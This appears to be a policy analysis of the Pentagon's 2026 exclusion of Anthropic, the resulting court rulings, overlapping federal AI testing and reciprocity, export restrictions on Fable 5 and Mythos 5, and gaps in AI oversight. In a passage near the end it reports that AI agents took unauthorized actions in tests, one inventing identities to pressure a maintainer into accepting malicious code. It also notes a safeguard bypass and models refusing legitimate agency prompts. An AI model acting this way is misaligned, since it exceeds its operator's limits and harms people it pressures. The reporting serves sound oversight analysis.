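Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued in May that if the Pentagon didn't trust Claude, it could simply stop buying it. But contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military. The majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining how each contractor used the model. According to the Clearinghouse, Anthropic had earlier argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

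The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterward. It said any error in the statutory notice was harmless because Hegseth later considered Anthropic's response and rejected it.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

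Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the terms before it in the list, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and so cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly says that she thought Anthropic met the definition.

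### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts don't really disagree about section 3252. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny. A court could consistently find both that Anthropic was not a covert adversary and that its training choices might deny the Pentagon a function.

They disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The February 24 meeting gives some support to the majority's view, because Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic refused his term and offered to leave the company alone if it accepted. But Michael listed the company's behavior in the press as one reason its risk level had risen. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

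Both motives were probably at work. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude from its own systems, but it does not explain well why a housing finance regulator had to drop Claude too, or why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from using it in unrelated business. Lin was reviewing all of these measures together, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so the results are less contradictory than they first appear.

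### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military has to know that the tools it plans around will work. This concern applies even if Anthropic would never commit sabotage, because nobody can list in advance everything a model will refuse to do, and Anthropic, which trains each new version, has strong views about some of the missions. Testing reduces this uncertainty but can't eliminate it. At the May hearing, Rao called the model a "fundamental black box," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

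The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would add to its two limits. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines." Michael claimed in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, the officers' alarm is understandable, because a commander can't phone a company for permission during an attack.

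Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

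This is a good argument for not depending on Anthropic, but a weaker one for the supply chain label, because any large model carries the same uncertainty. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Contractors' use of Claude is a better reason to do more than refuse to buy it, although Michael didn't mention that problem in his memo and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably handle it.

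Anthropic's best argument is that it was honest about what its product could not do. An aircraft maker might tell the Air Force that a drone isn't safe to fly in icing conditions and refuse to sell it for that purpose. The Air Force might be annoyed and buy a different drone, but it would be strange for it to call the warning an attack on its supply chain. Anthropic told the Pentagon about its limits before signing, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's networks. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

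The comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic would object to a model tracking Americans even if the model did it very well. The company told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values." Even on weapons, it could have disclosed Claude's error rates and left the decision to the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted some influence over how the military used its product. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was entitled to refuse, and the dispute is over what the government may do after refusing.

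### What the rulings mean for other vendors

Lin's ruling would let a vendor keep its restriction and defend it publicly. The vendor might lose the contract, but the government could not retaliate against the rest of its business. Her First Amendment holding matters more than her reading of section 3252, because the Pentagon can use section 4713 instead. But a trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges, while the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 is binding in the only court that can review designations under that section.

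That reading could apply to almost any major lab. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and they might meet the definition if such training counts as manipulation whatever the motive. A lab might meet it even after accepting an any-lawful-use clause, if its model still refused lawful requests. A lab may be a little safer if its limits exist only in a contract, because the majority relied heavily on restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" in Claude. But the majority also counted the argument over the contract as a reason for the Pentagon's doubts.

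An agency head must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority didn't ask for much detail on the second finding.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in the case. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors who use Claude consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Doing so would go further than the designation, which covers only Pentagon work, but a company may find it easier to ban a tool than to prove which projects used it. Some contractors may therefore cut all ties with Anthropic,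 even though the government can't lawfully order them to.

### What they mean for other agencies

For agencies outside the Pentagon, Lin's ruling matters most for now. She granted a permanent injunction barring agencies from carrying out the president's order. She also found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, had acted without legal authority when they cut off Anthropic. She rejected that claim against five others, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only interim steps, but her constitutional findings apply to them too.

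The ruling doesn't require anyone to buy Claude. An agency may still drop it for any lawful reason, such as a cheaper or better rival. Several agencies stayed interested in Anthropic's newer models during the case.

The D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion that applies only to the Pentagon and the companies that work for it. A veterans' hospital can therefore use a model that the Pentagon has officially labeled a national security risk. However, the head of any other agency could use Section 4713 to make a similar determination about that agency's contracts. Dunbar warned the court in May that the label could lead to wider exclusions across the government. If it did, Anthropic would have to bring each challenge in the D.C. Circuit, under the same legal interpretation it has just lost on.

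### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and courts rarely grant such requests.

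The government was expected to appeal in the California case, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but there has been no clear public confirmation that it did. It had already appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon will have lost under both statutes and will have to rely on its ordinary freedom to buy from other suppliers. If the court leaves the September ruling in place, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

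## Duplicated and conflicting requirements

When several agencies set rules for the same technology, they can repeat one another's work or undermine it. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for auditors and policymakers, defines three kinds of repetition:

- **Fragmentation:** more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service.
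- **Overlap:** agencies or programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries.
- **Duplication:** two or more agencies do the same things, or provide the same services to the same people.

Federal AI testing is fragmented. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* observed that the June 2026 order divided model testing among the NSA, CISA and others instead of giving CAISI the central role. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked on the approach behind that order with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies. CAISI and the NSA both measure how well models can hack, so they would duplicate each other's work if they ran the same tests on the same version of a model.

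GAO doesn't assume any of this is bad, since a large or complex problem may need several agencies. Its terms don't cover conflict, where obeying one agency means disobeying another or undoing its policy. Duplication mostly wastes time and money, while a conflict can leave a vendor or an official unable to satisfy everyone.

### Anthropic's approvals

Before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, federal officials had approved the company or its product several times. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the main steps.

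| Step | Who took it | What it covered | Did it examine the model's behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Whether the company could be trusted with classified work | No |
| FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, June 2025 | GSA and the Pentagon | Security of the cloud service | No |
| Two-year agreement, July 2025 | The Pentagon's AI office | Work to be done and payment | Not in itself |
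| Government-wide agreement, August 2025 | GSA | Supply of Claude to all three branches | Not in itself |

This scrutiny is extensive but involves little duplication. The clearance concerned the company, the authorization concerned the service, and the agreements concerned the sale. FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's impact levels, the two security reviews with the most in common, share a set of controls, and Anthropic received both approvals in the same month.

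None of these steps required anyone to check whether Claude gave good answers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A security reviewer would have had no reason to notice this problem, which Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix.

The Pentagon also tests the model's behavior, in addition to all the approvals in the table. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. Of the checks in the record, they come closest to testing whether the model can do the job.

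### How FedRAMP lets agencies reuse an approval

The government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess the same cloud service from scratch. Accepting another agency's test or approval in place of one's own is called reciprocity.

Under FedRAMP, a cloud company documents how its service meets a standard set of security controls, about 410 at the High level, and an accredited outside assessor tests them. An agency then reviews the results and authorizes the service, and other agencies can use the same file. Each agency still signs its own authorization, because its own data are at risk, but it shouldn't need to repeat the assessment. In 2022 Congress told agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, though an agency head can demand more after finding a demonstrable need.

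FedRAMP's savings are hard to estimate. In a January 2024 audit, GAO found that agencies' and companies' estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. They had counted different things, partly because OMB had not told them what to track. Agencies' use of the program grew by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023, measured by the number of authorizations. But in an earlier audit, 15 of 24 agencies said they sometimes used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized.

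Delay was the more common complaint. GSA, which runs the program, said in the summer of 2025 that its final review took about five weeks, down from more than a year. That doesn't include the time a company spends preparing, which can be much longer. GSA had also authorized more than 100 services that fiscal year, over twice as many as the year before.

GSA began redesigning FedRAMP in March 2025 under the name FedRAMP 20x. The new route relies more on automated checks and less on long written descriptions, and it does not require a company to have an agency sponsor. GSA also gave AI chat services priority.

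Defense and intelligence agencies accept only some of FedRAMP's results. The program covers unclassified information, so it can't approve a service for a secret network. At Impact Level 2, the Pentagon generally accepts a FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level. At Levels 4, 5 and 6, it starts from the FedRAMP assessment and adds military requirements. Reciprocity has been difficult even inside the department. In May 2024 the deputy secretary ordered Pentagon components to reuse one another's security tests unless the risk was too great.

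The intelligence agencies have their own rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503. As issued in 2008, it required them to accept one another's security assessments and to test only what a new setting changed.

### Whether reciprocity would work for model tests

Reciprocity should work well for capability evaluations. If CAISI finds that a model can write working attack code, that is a fact about the model, and a veterans' hospital doesn't need to test for it again. But the hospital needs to know which version CAISI tested. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so a test of one is poor evidence of what the other will refuse.

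Operational tests don't transfer nearly as well, because each one checks a particular job, though agencies could still share their methods.

Test results also go out of date faster than security approvals. When OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to its federal service, its existing FedRAMP authorization still applied, but a behavior test of the previous model would not have carried over in the same way. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. A reciprocity rule for model tests would therefore have to apply to a particular version, and agencies would need new results several times a year.

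The intelligence agencies' idea of testing only the differences is probably the best one to borrow. An Army command could accept CAISI's findings on hacking and spend its own time testing the model on convoys. Deciding what counts as a difference would be harder for a model than for a server, because new instructions or a connection to a new database can change a model's behavior unexpectedly. In section 1533, Congress told the Pentagon to work out how to use other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon will have to address this problem.

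### The case for redundancy

Some duplication is useful. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when administrative reformers treated overlap as waste. He borrowed from engineering the idea that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts if there are spares and the parts fail independently. An airliner, for example, can lose an engine and keep flying. By the same logic, a government with no overlap will fail whenever a single agency does.

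Suppose three agencies test a model for a dangerous flaw, and each test has a 30% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. That chance stays at 30% if the tests are identical, because they all catch the flaw or all miss it, so the government pays for two extra tests that don't improve detection.

Most real tests would fall in between. Suppose that 10% of flaws are invisible to all three agencies, perhaps because they appear only in very long sessions that nobody tries. For each test to miss 30% overall, it must miss about 22% of the remaining flaws. If the tests are otherwise independent, the chance that all three miss a flaw is about 11%, four times the figure for fully independent tests. A fourth test of the same kind would lower it only to about 10%. Having one of the three agencies run long sessions would help much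 more.

Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to the same specification, then ran a million test cases through every version. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. CAISI and the NSA could easily miss the same problems, especially if they hire similar experts and read the same research.

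Redundancy can also make people careless. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, warned in 2004 that guards may relax when they know others are also guarding the site. A benefits office might skip its own test because it heard that CAISI "tested" the model.

Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly flags a sound model 10% of the time, and any flag blocks the model, the government will block about 27% of sound models. Landau's argument works best when one tester's discovery leads someone with the power to act to look more closely. Several of the federal tests have no pass mark, so a discovery may lead to nothing. In June 2026, by contrast, two models went offline within days because of a single report.

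### Mythos and the Pentagon's exclusion

In April 2026, while suing the government, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company limited access to about 40 organizations, mostly so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

By then the courts had blocked the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products but left one of the Pentagon's two designations in force. Civilian agencies could therefore work with the company while the Pentagon excluded it.

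The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos anyway, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One of them said that use of Mythos was spreading within the department. By June there were claims, recounted in Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), that the NSA was using it for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were embedded at the agency.

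The NSA was not necessarily breaking any rule. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer had given the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. That grace period makes more sense for phasing out old tools than for adopting a new one. But the designation restricts contracts, and the NSA may not have bought anything, since Anthropic told the court that its security work had come "at no cost to national security customers."

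Even if the use was legal, it contradicted the department's policy. Pentagon lawyers argued in court that Anthropic was a danger to national security while some of their colleagues relied on its most powerful model. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Civilian agencies, by contrast, were free to use Mythos but often couldn't get it. CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not have access in April, although the NSA did and CAISI was reportedly testing the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OMB was also examining the model, but an official said this was "not giving access to anything to agencies," according to a Nextgov/FCW headline (2026).

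The confusion lasted into June. In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), five people familiar with the matter described agency technology chiefs' frustration. One said that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had imposed a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. If so, officials were still avoiding the company more than two months after Lin had blocked the president's order. Another source, more sympathetic to the office, said that it had sometimes lobbied for wider access and that agencies would still have to confirm and fix whatever the model found. With no official guidance available, Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs itself.

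Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* that CISA was using Mythos to check government code by July. Most of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, so the details may be wrong, but the court record confirms that Anthropic gave Mythos to some government partners.

Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explained in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that when the government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract effectively sets policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions, she said, because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon." The agencies that wanted Mythos planned to use it to find vulnerabilities in their software, and had no dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

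### The restriction on Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Three days later, the government forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States.

The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, issued the restriction in an "is-informed" letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited as authority a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that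 might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both were unusual grounds for this kind of order. The bureau had said in three published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

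Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The order was aimed at foreigners but therefore also cut off Americans, including some in the government. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, according to two people quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. A US official reportedly said that those who lost access included the NSA's red teams, who break into the government's own networks to find weaknesses.

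In NSPM-11, the White House told national security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off AI their personnel depended on. One week later, the Commerce Department sent a letter that led Anthropic to switch off such AI.

The Commerce Department had not asked the other agencies to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was a job for CAISI, which is also part of Commerce.

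Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that this opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model and that Anthropic had responded recklessly. A source close to the company replied that officials gave the company no details and simply asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes.

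Anthropic later said that older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, one part of Commerce had restricted a model whose safeguards another part considered strong. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and safeguards can be strong overall and still fail to block a particular technique.

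On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic announced on June 30 that the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were gone, and Fable 5 returned the next day. S&P Global called this a partial reversal, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations.

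The restriction also conflicted with the approach in the president's own policy. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that Commerce had only a consulting role in the June 2 order's testing process, yet it acted 10 days later, before the classified tests could have been ready. The restriction didn't violate the order, whose statement about mandatory licensing covers only the voluntary framework, but it changed what "voluntary" means to a developer. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

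## Risks and deployments that no rule covers

Several agencies may test the same model for hacking, while other risks and uses get no required test at all. A gap is a risk or deployment that no agency's rule covers, or that a rule covers but nobody enforces. Gaps arise in three ways:

1. No rule exists, perhaps because officials wrote the rules with a different danger in mind.
2. A rule exists, but an agency ignores it and nothing happens.
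3. A rule stops applying when a model changes or passes to another agency or network.

An exemption leaves a gap only when no other policy covers the exempted system, or when the policy that does leaves out something important. M-25-21, a civilian memo from the Executive Office of the President, excludes national security systems but refers agencies to other policies for them, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A missile's targeting software is therefore exempt from the memo but still has to pass weapons testing. A gap opened in June 2026, when President Trump rescinded the minimum practices for national security AI about three months before their replacement was due.

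### Open-weight models

On August 4, 2026, White House officials told major developers that the new voluntary testing program would not include open-weight models. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

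Sources told Axios that the program's unpublished framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If testers find a serious problem in a closed model, its developer can turn it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and some of those people will know how to remove its safeguards.

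The exclusion may be temporary. A White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they matched the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarized the WIRED story, and PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) also reported the plan. Some officials worried that businesses would avoid open models if only closed ones had government approval, and that a 30-day test would slow developers down. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have made the change.

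A voluntary American program is unlikely to get early access to models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The government can download and test those models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025. It can use the results to warn agencies and businesses about a model, but testing after release can't keep the model from spreading.

### Risks other than hacking

Because the NSA's label depends on hacking ability alone, a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could escape it.

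CAISI tests models for biological misuse, but no rule requires a developer to submit a model or fix the problems CAISI finds. CAISI might never learn of a small company with a specialized biology model.

It is harder to say who tests whether a model working on its own will do things its operator did not authorize. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. According to Nextgov/FCW, one agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm outside the test.

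A hacking benchmark might not catch this behavior, because it measures how well a model can break into a system, not whether the model will stay out when told to. In related work, CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation tested whether malicious instructions could hijack an AI agent. The White House requires national security AI to be controllable. But no public rule gives any federal agency the job of checking whether each new frontier model stays within its operator's limits, so most of this testing falls to the developers.

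Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that, as of that month, the White House had not finished deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

### The April 2026 deadline

Civilian agencies had a year to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. They reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, including projects still in development, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs.

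When the deadline arrived on April 3, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found very uneven results:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it complied; its one high-impact tool removes personal information from records |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed tools; retired four others or moved them back to development |
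| NASA | Said its one high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one tool; listed no appeal process for its other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled one tool as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact tool did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft assistants as not high-impact |
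| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

FedScoop reported no formal extensions and described only one waiver in use, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Energy Department listed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. These replies don't show how many assessments were late, because five large departments had published no update.

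The small number of waivers doesn't necessarily mean that agencies have the required safeguards in place. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, so the public can at least learn that a safeguard is missing. An agency can attract less attention by missing the deadline or deciding that its tool isn't high-impact after all.

Agencies had decided that 110 of their listed AI uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. Many argued that the AI's output was not a "principal basis" for any decision. Some of these classifications are surely right, since an office assistant that drafts emails shouldn't need an appeal process. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said it would be easier to ask whether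 the AI was part of the decision at all.

Homeland Security has the best-documented problems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, in May 2025. In January 2026, ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had no appeal process or suitable fail-safe, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The memo's deadline had not yet passed, so ICE may not have been breaking the rules, even though agents had been using the app on people for about eight months without a finished assessment.

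The department did not update its inventory until July 2026. By then it had filled in most of the missing safeguards. However, FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that ICE had relabeled a license plate reader, in use since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted the entries about its safeguards. The new label could exempt the reader from the minimum practices, and ICE did not explain the change. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers and also deleted its safeguard entries. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

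M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so if an agency misses the deadline to assess a tool and the tool misidentifies someone, that person can't sue over the missed deadline. The Federation of American Scientists warned that agencies with less money and expertise, including some whose tools most affect poor people, may struggle to build the safeguards.

### When a model changes after approval

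Suppose this time that the Army command wanting a model to plan supply convoys on a secret network tested the model thoroughly on past missions before approving it. Over the next year, the model changes in three ways.

First, the developer replaces the model with a newer version. NSPM-11 requires the government's approval before a company materially changes a model that national security personnel depend on, and the Pentagon evaluated each new Claude model before operational use. But no public rule clearly requires the command to repeat its own convoy test.

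Next, the command fine-tunes the model, training it further on the command's own records. The NSPM-11 rule about companies doesn't apply, because the command is making the change itself. The earlier tests covered only the model as it was before fine-tuning. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer might know how to check for this, but it may not be allowed to see the secret records or the resulting model.

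Finally, the command connects the model to software that orders fuel and sends instructions to drivers. The model is the same, but a mistake that used to produce a bad suggestion can now send trucks down the wrong road. Security officials would probably have to review the new connections, but they would check who can reach which data, not whether the model orders the right amount of fuel. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing after software changes, but it doesn't cover a convoy planner.

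A civilian agency has clearer duties. Under M-25-21, it must plan to reassess high-impact AI after a significant modification. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, OMB's companion memo on buying AI requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks. The memo only encourages agencies to require vendors to correct changes in performance.

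The governance policy and testing methods that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 could close this gap for classified networks, and may already have done so without the public knowing. The policy could simply require repeating the relevant tests whenever someone changes the model, its training data or its tools. If the command kept its several hundred past missions, rerunning them would take much less work than designing the first test did.

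### When a contractor uses the model

An agency keeps its duties when it hires a contractor. M-25-21 covers AI that others use "on behalf of" an agency, and OMB requires agencies to list AI that a third party developed or bought for them. If a benefits agency pays a company to screen claims with a model, the minimum practices should apply just as they would if the agency's own staff did the screening.

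It is less clear whether an agency's AI rules apply when it buys a service and the contractor decides to use AI. ICE has hired 13 companies to find people for immigration enforcement, partly through AI-assisted research. Each company may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, for a combined 650,000, according to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026). The better reading is that the companies use the AI on ICE's behalf, because a wrong address could send armed agents to the wrong house, though ICE might say that it is buying addresses, not AI. Even if the rules apply, someone at ICE would have to ask each company which tools it uses and how often they are wrong.

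The memo's definition of an agency leaves out facilities that the government owns and contractors operate, including laboratories that do national defense research. Los Alamos is one of these facilities. The Energy Department reported the laboratory's AI anyway, perhaps because the laboratory used it on the department's behalf. But a laboratory that used a model only for its own purposes might not have to follow the minimum practices.

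If a contractor's system counts as a national security system, the contractor needs to know which military or intelligence rules replace the civilian practices. The surest way to inform the contractor is to put those rules in the contract.

### Telling other agencies about a failure

Suppose a veterans' hospital discovers that a model sometimes drops the word "no" when it summarizes medical records, so that "no history of stroke" becomes "history of stroke." A military clinic uses the same model. The hospital should fix or stop using its own tool, but none of the seven minimum practices requires it to warn the clinic.

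Federal cybersecurity law requires civilian agencies to report security incidents to CISA. A bad summary probably wouldn't count as one, since nobody broke in and no data leaked. The June order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the National Cyber Director, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. The clearinghouse might help agencies share software flaws, but it isn't an obvious place to report medical errors.

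M-25-21 requires agencies to share custom-built AI code and models with one another, with some exceptions, and to reuse assessments of AI performance. The hospital could share its findings under that policy. But agencies have been slow to share even what they learn from buying AI. GAO (2026) suggested that OMB use existing groups, such as the council of agencies' chief AI officers, to share ways of handling AI's privacy problems. That council could also circulate warnings about failures.

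Sharing warnings is harder if the clinic's model runs on a classified network. The hospital can send its warning in, but staff on the classified network may not be able to send one out if it would reveal a mission. The vendor could normally warn all its customers, but it may never learn about a failure on a network it can't see. Officials could avoid much of this problem by removing the mission details and reporting only the model's version and the type of error.

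### Whether existing law already covers these cases

Some would argue that these gaps are smaller than they look, because agencies using AI must still follow the Constitution, privacy statutes and the law of armed conflict. M-25-21 directs agencies to keep following other laws that apply to AI. Inspectors general can investigate misuse, and the Pentagon reviews weapons before it uses them.

This objection is largely right about deliberate abuse. An agency that used an open-weight model to deny benefits by race would break the same laws as one that did it by hand. It is also fairly strong for weapons, because the Pentagon requires testing in advance and again after changes.

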